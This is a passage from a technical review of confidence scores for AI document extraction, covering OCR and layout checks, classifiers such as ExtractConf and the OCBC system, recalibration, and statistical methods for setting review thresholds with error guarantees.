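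Without the filter, AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, a result Cacioli labels exploratory because it was outside the registered plan. The model then gave confidence scores of almost only 5% or 95%, which leaves a business two settings to choose from, and it still lost 7.5 points of accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was absent from the training, AUROC reached only 0.616. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal itself, but that signal counts correct samples, which requires knowing the right answer. A pipeline in operation can count only samples that agree, so the 0.999 is little evidence of how well ordinary self-consistency works.

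Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, train a model to write only the parts of a response it can produce reliably and to omit the rest. On an invoice, such a model would leave a field blank instead of giving it a low score. A blank is easy to route to a reviewer, but without a score the business has no threshold to adjust when the documents change.

### Verbalized confidence or token probability?

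Whether verbalized confidence or token probability works better depends on the model, the task and the metric, and sometimes on the metric alone. In the Qwen3-32B results, verbalized confidence has the higher AUROC (0.661 against 0.623), while token probability has the larger stepwise area under the accuracy-rejection curve (0.723 against 0.713). In Kim and Kang's experiment, the better method changed with the prompt. Kumar found the two about equal on invoices.

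The best-known evidence for verbalized confidence comes from Tian and colleagues in 2023. They compared it with probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers, because many interfaces did not return token probabilities. Verbalized confidence was clearly better calibrated on GPT-4, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.078 on trivia questions. It did worse on science questions with Claude 1, where its ECE was 0.265 against 0.216.

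A business whose interface returns log-probabilities can test both scores before choosing one. It can record them for a few hundred labelled fields, under the exact prompt it will use in production, and compare the error rates among accepted fields at the coverage it needs. The comparison should also include the digit-weighted score, which uses both the number the model outputs and the probabilities behind it. Without log-probabilities, the realistic options are verbalized confidence and repeated sampling. Averaging the verbalized number over several samples gives more possible thresholds but costs several times as much.

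## Confidence scores that also use the document

A model's token probabilities measure how plausible a text is, and a misreading can be more plausible than the words on the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) demonstrates this using page images with altered words. Traditional OCR software never restored the original words, but most VLMs restored a substantial share of them. The models with the strongest language priors did this most often. Given an invoice from "Jonson Ltd", such a model might write "Johnson Ltd" and give it a high probability because that is the usual spelling.

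A model can also read the characters correctly but take them from the wrong place, for example by returning the print date in the footer instead of the issue date. Running the same model again often repeats the error. Evidence from the page, or from a different kind of reading, is more likely to expose it.

### Checks against the page

The simplest check searches the OCR text for the value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a typical sequence of searches, first for an exact match, then for a close one in case the formatting differs, and then for the value beside an expected label such as "Amount Due:". A value that appears nowhere on the page is probably invented, and one beside the wrong label may be a real number assigned to the wrong field. In the method used by Harikrishnan and colleagues, a small VLM first marks the region that supports the value, and OCR then tests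 whether the words inside it match.

These checks depend on the OCR being right. If the VLM reads a smudged 8 correctly and the OCR software returns a 3, a correct value looks unsupported. Pipelines therefore also measure how legible the region is. OCR software reports a confidence for each word, and a Laplacian filter measures sharpness. The filter responds where brightness changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a printed stroke, so its response varies much more over sharp print than over blurred print. Measuring sharpness only around the value is useful because a fold or a stamp can spoil one field on an otherwise clean page.

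### Format and arithmetic

Format rules reject a date in a thirteenth month or a currency code that doesn't exist. Some identifiers also include check digits. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two, which make the whole number, after a fixed rearrangement, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading any single digit changes the remainder.

Arithmetic within a document can reveal misread amounts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), which presents a framework without experiments, gives the example of a bank statement on which a payroll payment of 480,000 reduces the balance from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250. If the model drops the minus sign, the calculated balance is 3,090,250, which doesn't match the statement. But this check misses some errors, such as swapping the net amount and the tax, which still add up to the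 total. Lonkar therefore recommends recording the arithmetic result separately from the evidence on the page.

In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) measured how well such checks separate correct extractions from incorrect ones. They trained Ministral-8B, a small text-only model from 2024, to extract up to 53 kinds of field from receipts. A receipt passed if every extracted value appeared word for word in the OCR text and the amounts agreed to within 0.5%.

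The model got every field right on 74 of the 100 test receipts in the CORD dataset. All 100 passed the OCR check, and 85 passed the arithmetic check. Those 85 included 71 correct receipts and 14 with errors, so the arithmetic check caught 12 of the 26 receipts with errors and rejected three correct ones.

The receipts in SROIE, a second dataset, are more complicated and contain more unrelated text, and only 16.9% had entirely correct outputs. The OCR check passed 61.1% of all receipts, and 19.7% of those had correct outputs, which is 12.0% of the total. The check therefore rejected nearly three in ten of the correct outputs. That is more than Hemmer and colleagues' description suggests, since they expected OCR errors to cause few problems.

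Errors get through partly because the system tests an equation only when all its fields have values. If the model extracts the line items but omits the total, the system can't check their sum. Correct values can also fail the checks. The hand-corrected labels broke at least one rule on 3.5% of CORD receipts and 4.5% of SROIE receipts, mostly because of decimal commas, unusual discounts and amounts that were cropped or faded. A few failed because the shop had added wrong. Because of these false alarms, it makes more sense for each check to raise or lower a confidence score than to decide alone.

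### A second reading

Another way to check a value is to have a different model read the page. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) scores OCR output by how closely several VLMs agree, on the assumption that models tend to agree on correct readings but make different errors. The method needs no labelled examples. Running the same model again is a weaker check. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), repeated runs of one model generally agreed with each other more than with other models or with the human labels.

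However, different models sometimes give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models were both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so considerably more often than that, and two closely related Llama models picked the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

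In an invented example, two models each misread 10% of fields, and the pipeline accepts a field when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of fields. Suppose they give the same wrong value in a tenth of those cases. They then agree correctly on 81% of fields and wrongly on 0.1%, so the error rate among accepted fields is about 0.1%. Now suppose each model still misreads 10% of fields, but both are wrong on 5% of fields and give the same wrong value in 60% of those cases. They then agree correctly on 85% of fields and wrongly on 3%, and the error rate among accepted fields rises to 3.4%.

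Disagreement can also come from an unclear question. In the court study, models classified why police had stopped a driver. Human annotators, like the models, disagreed about whether erratic driving meant suspected intoxication or a traffic violation. Sending such a field to a reviewer adds another opinion, and the lasting fix is to write a clearer rule for classifying these cases.

### ExtractConf: two readings by one model

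Kumar's invoice system, ExtractConf, runs GPT-4o twice on each invoice, with a different task each time. In the first call, Hunter, the model must give a value for every field, so it tends to invent values for fields that are missing or ambiguous. In the second, Mapper, it scans the page and lists the values it finds. It can leave fields out, and tends to miss those that don't stand out. If the two calls return different values, the field is doubtful. If only Hunter returns a value, the model may have invented it because the prompt required one.

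Both calls also return the text near each value. The system matches this text to OCR words, draws a box around them, and measures OCR confidence and sharpness inside the box. It also measures the distance between Hunter's box and Mapper's, because identical values from opposite ends of the page may match only by coincidence. A box may be in the wrong place if the model returns text that wasn't near the value it read.

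| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 14 | Token probabilities from each call, and how widely the probability was spread over other tokens |
| OCR | 12 | Whether the value appears in the OCR text, how many close matches it has, OCR confidence |
| Agreement | 2 | Whether Hunter's and Mapper's values are identical, and how similar they are |
| Position and sharpness | 7 | Match between reported and actual nearby text, distance between boxes, sharpness |
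| Field type | 5 | Number, date, code, short text or free text |

A boosted-tree classifier combines the 40 features into one score. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Kumar trained it on 1,072 labelled fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices, and tested it on 267 others. The last column below is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted fields averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

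| Score | AUROC | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.705 | 0.145 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Classifier on position and sharpness | 0.814 | 0.103 |
| Classifier on agreement | 0.828 | 0.102 |
| Classifier on model uncertainty | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Classifier on OCR | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Classifier on everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.065 |
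| Full ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.043 |

The classifier on model uncertainty reaches 0.880 without OCR or image features. Most of the gain over the mean log-probability therefore seems to come from training on labelled examples, from which the classifier learns how to weigh several probability statistics for each field type. A business that already has log-probabilities and a thousand checked fields could try this classifier before building anything else.

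Kumar concludes from the OCR result that the document, not the model, causes extraction errors, but the evidence for this is thin. With 196 correct and 71 wrong fields, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 is about 0.02, larger than the 0.016 difference between the OCR and model-uncertainty classifiers. In addition, the two most influential features measure how much of the nearby OCR text closely matches the extracted value. Kumar describes this agreement between two readings as readability, which goes further than the features' definition.

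Kumar reports an area of 0.043 for the full system, which is too low for its AUROC of 0.928. With 196 correct fields and 71 wrong ones, there are 13,916 pairs of a correct and a wrong field, and that AUROC means about 1,000 of them are in the wrong order. A perfect ranking would have an area of about 0.039. Swapping a correct field at rank *k* with a wrong one at rank *k* + 1 adds 1/(267*k*) to the area. Since *k* is at most 266, 1,000 swaps add at least 0.014, so the area should be at least about 0.054. Either one of the reported figures is wrong or Kumar calculated the area in an unusual way.

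Kumar's claim of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage exceeds the ceiling on accepted accuracy, but the abstract's figure of 99.1% in the top confidence band is possible. If that band came from the same test set, it contained exactly one error, because two errors at 99.1% accuracy would require at least 209 correct fields and the test set has only 196. One error at that accuracy means the band held 106 to 117 fields, so ExtractConf reached 99.1% at 40% to 44% coverage, about half of what the paper claims.

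### The OCBC system: perception, layout and validation

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, describe a system from OCBC, a Singapore bank. The system gives a boosted-tree classifier 34 features in three groups, called channels.

The perception channel covers the legibility of the region, the difference between the VLM's value and the OCR text, and properties of the value, such as its length and its share of easily confused characters like 0 and O. It also includes the VLM's verbalized confidence. The validation channel applies format, checksum and arithmetic rules and records whether a second VLM returned the same value.

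The layout channel tests whether a value is where that field normally appears, using past pages that look similar. It works in four steps.

1. The system lays a grid of 32 by 32 cells over the page and marks every cell that contains text. The pattern shows where the text is, whatever the words are.
2. It finds the 50 past pages with the most similar patterns.
3. It locates the value relative to a nearby label, preferably one to the left on the same line, otherwise one above. It divides the offset by the label's height, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the scan. A date 80 pixels to the right of a label 10 pixels high has an offset of (8, 0), and at twice the resolution it still does.
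4. It compares this offset with a probability distribution for the field. The distribution starts from the field's positions across all past documents, then shifts towards its positions on the similar pages, with more weight for closer matches.

If many similar pages have the issue date in the same spot, the distribution is narrow and a date elsewhere scores low. When a value appears several times on the page, the system averages the probability over all its positions. Taking the highest probability would make a common number look right merely because one copy was in a likely position.

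When no similar page exists, the distribution stays at its starting point, the field's general range of positions. This range is wide, so the layout channel provides little evidence about any particular value. The classifier also receives the effective number of similar pages, and a low number reduces its confidence. Jin and colleagues therefore expect new templates to go to reviewers, and each template to become familiar once a few of its documents are in the index. This is plausible, but their results are averages over whole datasets, with no separate error rate for new templates. A new template could also have the same text pattern as an old one but different field positions, and the distribution would then favor the wrong position for the date.

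They tested the system with two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on DocILE invoices, synthetic invoices (FATURA) and advertising order forms (VRDU). Ranges in the table cover the two models. The coverage columns give the share of fields the system could accept while keeping the error rate among accepted fields at or below the target, with thresholds set by a procedure called Learn-Then-Test.

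| Documents | Score | AUROC | Coverage, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target | Coverage, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | Verbalized | 0.70–0.74 | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.6% | 0.6–12.2% |
| DocILE | Three channels | 0.91 | 20.7–21.4% | 39.3–42.6% | 58.0–61.1% |
| DocILE | With both VLMs | 0.92 | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| FATURA | Verbalized | 0.60–0.61 | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–7.0% | 0.4–18.1% |
| FATURA | Three channels | 0.99–1.00 | 62.4–66.6% | 66.3–70.5% | 74.8–79.5% |
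| FATURA | With both VLMs | 1.00 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| VRDU | Verbalized | 0.55–0.60 | 0.1–1.5% | 0.1–2.9% | 0.2–10.4% |
| VRDU | Three channels | 0.92–0.93 | 25.7–35.9% | 60.5–66.9% | 78.7–79.7% |
| VRDU | With both VLMs | 0.93 | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

Self-consistency over five samples did no better than verbalized confidence. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, and its coverage at a 10% target never exceeded 0.4%.

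When the two VLMs disagree, the combined version keeps the value with the higher score, so it can correct errors as well as detect them. On VRDU, it accepted 83.8% of fields with at most 20% of those wrong, so at least 67% of all fields were right, compared with about 63% to 64% for each VLM alone.

Base accuracy was low, between 52% and 64%, which limits coverage. On DocILE, Qwen was right on 51.7% of fields, so even with a perfect confidence score, the system could accept only 57% of them at a 10% error target. With the three channels, it accepted 39%. On the synthetic invoices, it accepted 62.4% at a 5% target, where the maximum was 63.4%. Real invoices are the more useful guide. On those, the system accepted between a fifth and just over a quarter of fields at a 5% target, and a bank would probably want a lower error rate than that.

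Base accuracy was low partly because of how Jin and colleagues defined a correct value. Names, addresses and identifiers had to match the label exactly after removing case, accents and punctuation, so a supplier name with one extra word was wrong. The rule for dates was looser and ignored the order of day and month, so 3 April and 4 March counted as the same date. Strict text matching may also make errors easier to predict. The number of words in a value and its share of digits were among the more influential perception features, as you would expect if the classifier had learned that long text fields often fail an exact match. A business that accepts small differences in an address would have fewer errors, but they might be harder to find.

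The layout channel accounted for 49% of the influence on the score, perception for 39% and validation for 12%, by a standard method of dividing credit among features. The format and arithmetic rules added little because most wrong values were well formed and the documents had no identifiers with checksums. Such rules should be more useful on payment orders, where a wrong account number is also more costly.

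For each dataset, the researchers built the layout index and trained the classifier on other documents from the same collection. The AUROCs of 0.90 and above therefore apply to a pipeline that has already processed and labelled many documents of the kind it receives. On DocILE, the result is close to Kumar's 0.928 and is based on about 5,000 fields per model instead of 267.

### A print date taken for an issue date

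In one OCBC example, Gemini was asked for the issue date of a confirmation from a broadcaster. It returned 08/06/2020, the print date in the footer, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The correct date, 07/21/2020, was next to the label "Date Entered".

| Check | Result for 08/06/2020 |
|---|---|
| Does the value appear on the page? | Yes, in the footer |
| Is the print legible? | Yes |
| Is it a valid date? | Yes |
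| Do the amounts add up? | Does not apply |
| Is it where issue dates usually are? | No |
| Does the second VLM agree? | No, Qwen returned 07/21/2020 |

Gemini read the date correctly, so every check on the reading passes. A rule that the issue date must precede the due date would help only if payment was due before 6 August. Only the position check and the second model count against the value, but they are enough for the system to score Gemini's date 0.083 and keep Qwen's, which scored 0.943. All four published examples are successes, so they illustrate the method but don't indicate how often it works.

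If the broadcaster moved the print date to the top of the page, where the issue date used to be, the position check could support the wrong value. Only the second model could then catch the error.

### Classifiers on the model's internal numbers

Another approach trains a classifier on the model's hidden states (its internal activations). MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, tested this on job titles from résumés. They gave a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, the résumé and a job title, and asked whether the title was correct. The model's written answers caught 12.9% of the wrong titles. A classifier on its hidden states for the last three tokens of the same prompt caught 98.8%, but also sent about 5% of the correct titles to review.

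The task was easier than checking a real extraction because the wrong job titles were either blank or absent from the résumé. A text search might have found many of them. In the test version with a realistic 5% error rate, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 85 wrong titles.

*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a model. The system fills database tables from text with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and classifiers on the model's hidden states flag doubtful values for correction. On long legal contracts, correction raised accuracy from 81.3% to 97.9%, and the system flagged 7.2% of the correct values. Flagging by the model's elicited confidence raised accuracy only to 86.3%. The classifiers needed 200 labelled values for each query, 50 for training and 150 for calibration. The system worked from text, so the result doesn't show how well it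 would handle poor scans.

For text in images, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across four datasets, the classifiers correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for token probability and 72.2% for a VLM trained to judge answers. Self-consistency generally transferred better to a different dataset. Harikrishnan and colleagues also found that hidden states lost their advantage over log-probabilities on unfamiliar documents.

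The gain may be small when a pipeline already has good signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used information from the model's output. AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where the output signals were already nearly perfect, it rose by 0.004 or less.

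## Choosing the threshold

A business can set the threshold based on its costs, the hours its reviewers have, or the error rate it will tolerate. With enough labelled outputs, it can also put an upper bound on the true error rate.

| Procedure | What the business supplies | What it fixes | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Cost of a review and of an error, calibrated score | Threshold | Coverage, accepted error rate |
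| Capacity rule | Reviewers' hours, recent scores | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
| Error budget | Target error rate, labelled outputs | Error rate on those outputs | Coverage, true error rate |
| Guarantee | Target, confidence level, more labelled outputs | Upper limit on the true error rate | Coverage, which may be zero |

### Review cost against error cost

Suppose a field has probability *q* of being correct, a review costs *c* and an accepted error costs *L*. Accepting the field has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*. Sending it to a reviewer costs *c*, plus *rL* if a fraction *r* of fields are still wrong after review. Accepting is at least as cheap when

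(1 − *q*)*L* ≤ *c* + *rL*, which means *q* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L* − *r*.

Lonkar gives this rule for financial documents. With perfect reviewers, it reduces to Chow's rule, so if a review costs 0.50 and an error costs 25, *c*/*L* is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. If reviewers get 1% of fields wrong, the threshold drops to 0.97, because a review no longer removes all the risk of error.

Errors cost more in some fields than in others, so no single threshold suits them all. If a wrong bank account number costs 500, the threshold is 0.999 with perfect reviewers and 0.989 with reviewers who err 1% of the time. If a wrong delivery address costs 2, the corresponding thresholds are 0.75 and 0.74. With a 1% reviewer error rate, the threshold stays below 0.99 however costly the error, because review can't improve the accuracy of a field that is already 99% likely to be right.

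*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) compares whole policies by their expected cost per output, which is coverage times the average cost of an accepted output, plus the cost of a review times the share rejected. The GLiDE model described earlier accepted 56% of outputs at a threshold of 0.9, and 2.6% of those were wrong. At the prices above, that costs 0.56 × 0.026 × 25 + 0.44 × 0.50, or about 0.58 per output. Reviewing every output would cost 0.50, so even a threshold as high as 0.9 costs more than no automation here.

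The review cost is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. It also tunes its threshold on held-out labelled data by adding up the cost at each candidate threshold and choosing the one with the lowest total, so it doesn't need a calibrated score.

The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are, since time spent on one field delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of this delay to the price of reviewer time. If a backlog raises the total cost of a review from 0.50 to 1.00, the threshold in the example falls from 0.98 to 0.96.

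### Recalibrating the score

The cost rule works only with a calibrated score. Few raw scores are calibrated, so the usual remedy is to use labelled outputs to fit a map from raw scores to corrected ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared three such maps on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, using questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point to wrong answers.

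Two of the maps are easiest to follow in terms of odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.

- Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant *T*. With *T* = 2, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the score becomes 0.75.
- Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant *a* and adds another constant *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −3.3, it divides the odds by about 27, which gives 1 to 3, or a score of 0.25.
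- Isotonic regression is the step function that Kumar used on invoice scores.

Temperature scaling can never move a score from above 0.5 to below it, since dividing a positive logit by *T* leaves it positive. This limits how well it can correct a model that is usually wrong but always confident. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Eight of the 22 model-task pairs ran into the 0.5 limit. Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case, but all three maps slightly worsened Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on ARC, which was already 0.023.

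The map has to fit the particular model and task. In the 14 model-task pairs where temperature scaling could work, one temperature for all of them left an average ECE of 0.157. A separate temperature for each task gave 0.155, and one for each pair gave 0.072.

Order-preserving recalibration doesn't change which outputs a pipeline can accept. Let *g* be the recalibration map, which is strictly increasing, so a higher old score always gets a higher new one. Then a score *s* is at least *t* exactly when *g*(*s*) is at least *g*(*t*). The threshold *g*(*t*) on the new scale therefore accepts the same outputs as *t* on the old scale, with the same coverage and errors. This holds for every threshold, so the risk-coverage curve is unchanged.

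Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when *a* is positive, as it was in all 22 pairs. Isotonic regression has flat steps, which map different scores to the same value. In Shen's study, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct scores to 5.3, leaving fewer places to set a threshold.

Recalibration is also least precise where the cost rule depends on it most. A sample of 100 labelled fields scored near 0.98 should contain about two errors. A third error raises the estimated error rate from 2% to 3% and the expected cost of accepting such a field from 0.50 to 0.75.

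### Reviewers' capacity

Sometimes the cost of a review can't be estimated, but reviewers' capacity is limited. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives this as the reason for limiting the share of rejected inputs directly. If 10,000 fields arrive each day and reviewers can check 1,500, coverage must be at least 85%, so the threshold is the score that 15% of recent outputs fall below. Setting it this way requires no labels or calibration, since only the order of the scores matters.

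If the threshold is set to accept 85% of fields, the error rate among accepted fields depends on the inputs. When 90% of fields are correct, a perfect confidence score could keep every error out of the accepted 85%. If a batch of poor scans lowers base accuracy to 70%, at least 15 of every 85 accepted fields will be wrong, or about 18%. A pipeline that resets the threshold each day to keep coverage at 85% would still send 1,500 fields to the reviewers, so nobody could detect the drop in accuracy from the size of the queue.

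Yes-or-no decisions need two thresholds when the score is the probability of "yes". For example, when checking whether an invoice is a duplicate, scores of 0.02 and 0.98 are both confident answers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of reviews, reviewing the cases with scores closest to 0.5 yields the most correct decisions. A business that cares more about catching duplicates might instead maximise F1, which balances missed duplicates against false alarms. The best cut-off is then half the F1 achieved, or 0.4 for an F1 of 0.8, and the cases most worth reviewing are no longer centred on 0.5.

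### An error budget

A third option, the error budget, is to set a target error rate for accepted outputs and accept as many as that target allows. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the cost rule, the capacity rule and the error budget all lead to accepting outputs whose chance of error is below a cut-off. The three rules differ only in where they put the cut-off. Each may have to choose at random among outputs exactly on it.

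That difference can be large, because the budget applies to the average. Suppose 80 fields each have a 1% chance of being wrong and 20 fields each have a 20% chance. Accepting all 100 gives 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 expected errors, which is within a 5% budget. But if an error costs 25, accepting one of the 20 riskier fields has an expected cost of 5.00, ten times the price of a review. A business that can estimate what its errors cost is better off with the cost rule.

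Before searching for a threshold, it is worth checking that the budget can be met under the ceiling on accepted accuracy. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the same ceiling to calculate how much review a target requires. On a task that extracts names from news text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%, so a 10% error target requires reviewing at least 15.6% of outputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

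To apply the budget, one labels a sample of outputs, calculates the error rate among the outputs accepted at each threshold, and chooses the lowest threshold that meets the target.

### Why the best-looking threshold is optimistic

The threshold chosen this way tends to do worse on new outputs than on the sample. Suppose it accepts 100 labelled fields and its true error rate is 6%. Those fields will contain five or fewer errors about 44% of the time, so the threshold will often appear to meet a 5% budget. Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because the search keeps the loosest one that passes, and some pass by luck.

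The observed error rate also rises and falls as the threshold decreases. On the ten-field invoice in the opening section, the error rate was 20% at a threshold of 0.90, but a search for the lowest threshold within a 15% error budget would skip 0.90 and choose 0.80.

A small safety margin isn't always enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule that takes the loosest passing threshold with such a margin. The rule exceeded its target on average, even though the calibration examples and new inputs came from the same distribution. The paper's replacement rule starts from a threshold certified on separate data and searches a limited number of steps beyond it.

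In Kotte's tests, thresholds chosen without a guarantee missed their target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. A business might accept that risk for errors that do little harm, but it can't tell whether its own threshold misses the target.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

A guarantee is calculated from the number of errors among the accepted outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains why standard statistics apply to this number. For a threshold fixed in advance, each labelled output is rejected, accepted and correct, or accepted and wrong. If the outputs are independent draws from one source, the number of errors among *n* accepted outputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin.

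The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors falls to 5%. If a threshold accepts *n* examples and none is wrong, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a true error rate *p*, so the limit is above zero even when the sample has no errors. With no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted examples to meet a 5% error budget, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 59. A 1% budget requires at least 299.

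Each additional threshold the business tries increases the chance that one passes only because of a lucky sample. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which keeps the chance that any of them does to at most 5%. Meeting a 1% error budget then requires 597 accepted examples with no errors among them.

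| Errors seen | 5% budget, one threshold | 5% budget, 20 thresholds | 1% budget, one threshold | 1% budget, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 | 473 | 818 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 | 628 | 1,009 |

The 597 examples must all be accepted outputs, so if the threshold accepts 60% of outputs, obtaining them means labelling about 1,000. The candidate thresholds must also be fixed before anyone looks at which outputs are wrong. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes scanning the calibration scores with and without the correction. Scanning without it accepts more outputs but gives no certificate.

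The choice of bound also affects how many examples are needed. Hoeffding's inequality, one of three bounds that Kotte tested, also works for outputs that are partly right, but it ignores how rare the errors are. In the form Kotte uses, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% requires 738 accepted examples without an error, compared with 59 for Clopper-Pearson.

### Learn-Then-Test

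Dividing the significance level by the number of thresholds is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same outputs. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate exceeds the budget. The test calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate equalled the budget, and the threshold is certified if that probability is small enough.

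Their framework allows several ways of combining the tests. One is the Bonferroni correction. Another, fixed-sequence testing, starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it one step at a time and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. Here is an invented example with a 5% budget:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
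| 0.99 | 70 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.97 | 110 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 0.93 | 180 | 5 | 11.0% |
| 0.91 | 220 | 5 | 3.4% |

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the five thresholds would have to score 1% or less, and none does. With fixed-sequence testing, the first three thresholds pass and testing stops when 0.93 fails, so the business can use 0.95. The procedure never tests 0.91, which would have passed.

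Because the procedure stops at the first failed test, it can safely run each test at the full 5% level. To certify any threshold whose true error rate is over budget, it must pass the test at the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The method's weakness is its starting point. If the strictest threshold accepts only 40 examples, it fails a 5% budget even with no errors, and the search ends immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this on photographs, where their target was a looser 15%, by excluding thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples. *I-CALM* (2026) starts from several points along the sequence and divides the 5% among them. Jin and colleagues' coverage figures for the OCBC system already include the reduction caused by this statistical caution.

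### Certifying eleven small models

Shen applied the Clopper-Pearson bound, with the correction for many thresholds, to the eleven models. Each model had 200 calibration questions for each task. The test sets held 1,271 questions from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA. At a 20% error budget and 95% confidence, the procedure found an acceptable threshold for three of the 22 model-task pairs:

| Model and task | Base accuracy | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
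|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a 10% budget, it found none. In the first two rows, the model was within the 20% budget without routing. Routing brought a model from over the budget to under it only in the third row, where more than half of the questions went to a person.

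The size of the calibration set explains much of this. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number of distinct scores in the study, accepting all 200 calibration questions passes a 20% error budget only if at most 24 answers (12%) are wrong. A 10% budget allows at most 8 wrong answers (4%), and even the most accurate model got 8.2% of the ARC test questions wrong. Luck also plays a part. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, more than Qwen2.5-7B, but received no threshold. At that accuracy, the expected number of errors in 200 questions is about 22, so a few more would exceed the limit of 24.

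The models' stated confidence also predicted poorly which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of at most 0.655. A more predictive score would make it possible to certify a smaller set of answers with fewer errors. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the sample-size lesson applies to document extraction better than the coverage figures do.

Shen then chose thresholds on ARC for a 20% budget and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the budget before calibration:

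| Model | Coverage on TruthfulQA | Accepted error rate | Above budget, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 29.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 30.6 |

Four of the five thresholds accepted nearly everything on TruthfulQA, the harder task, because the models' accuracy fell but their confidence didn't. Three of the models had no certified threshold on ARC, so their thresholds must have come from observed error rates alone. Even a threshold certified on ARC would have had no guarantee on TruthfulQA.

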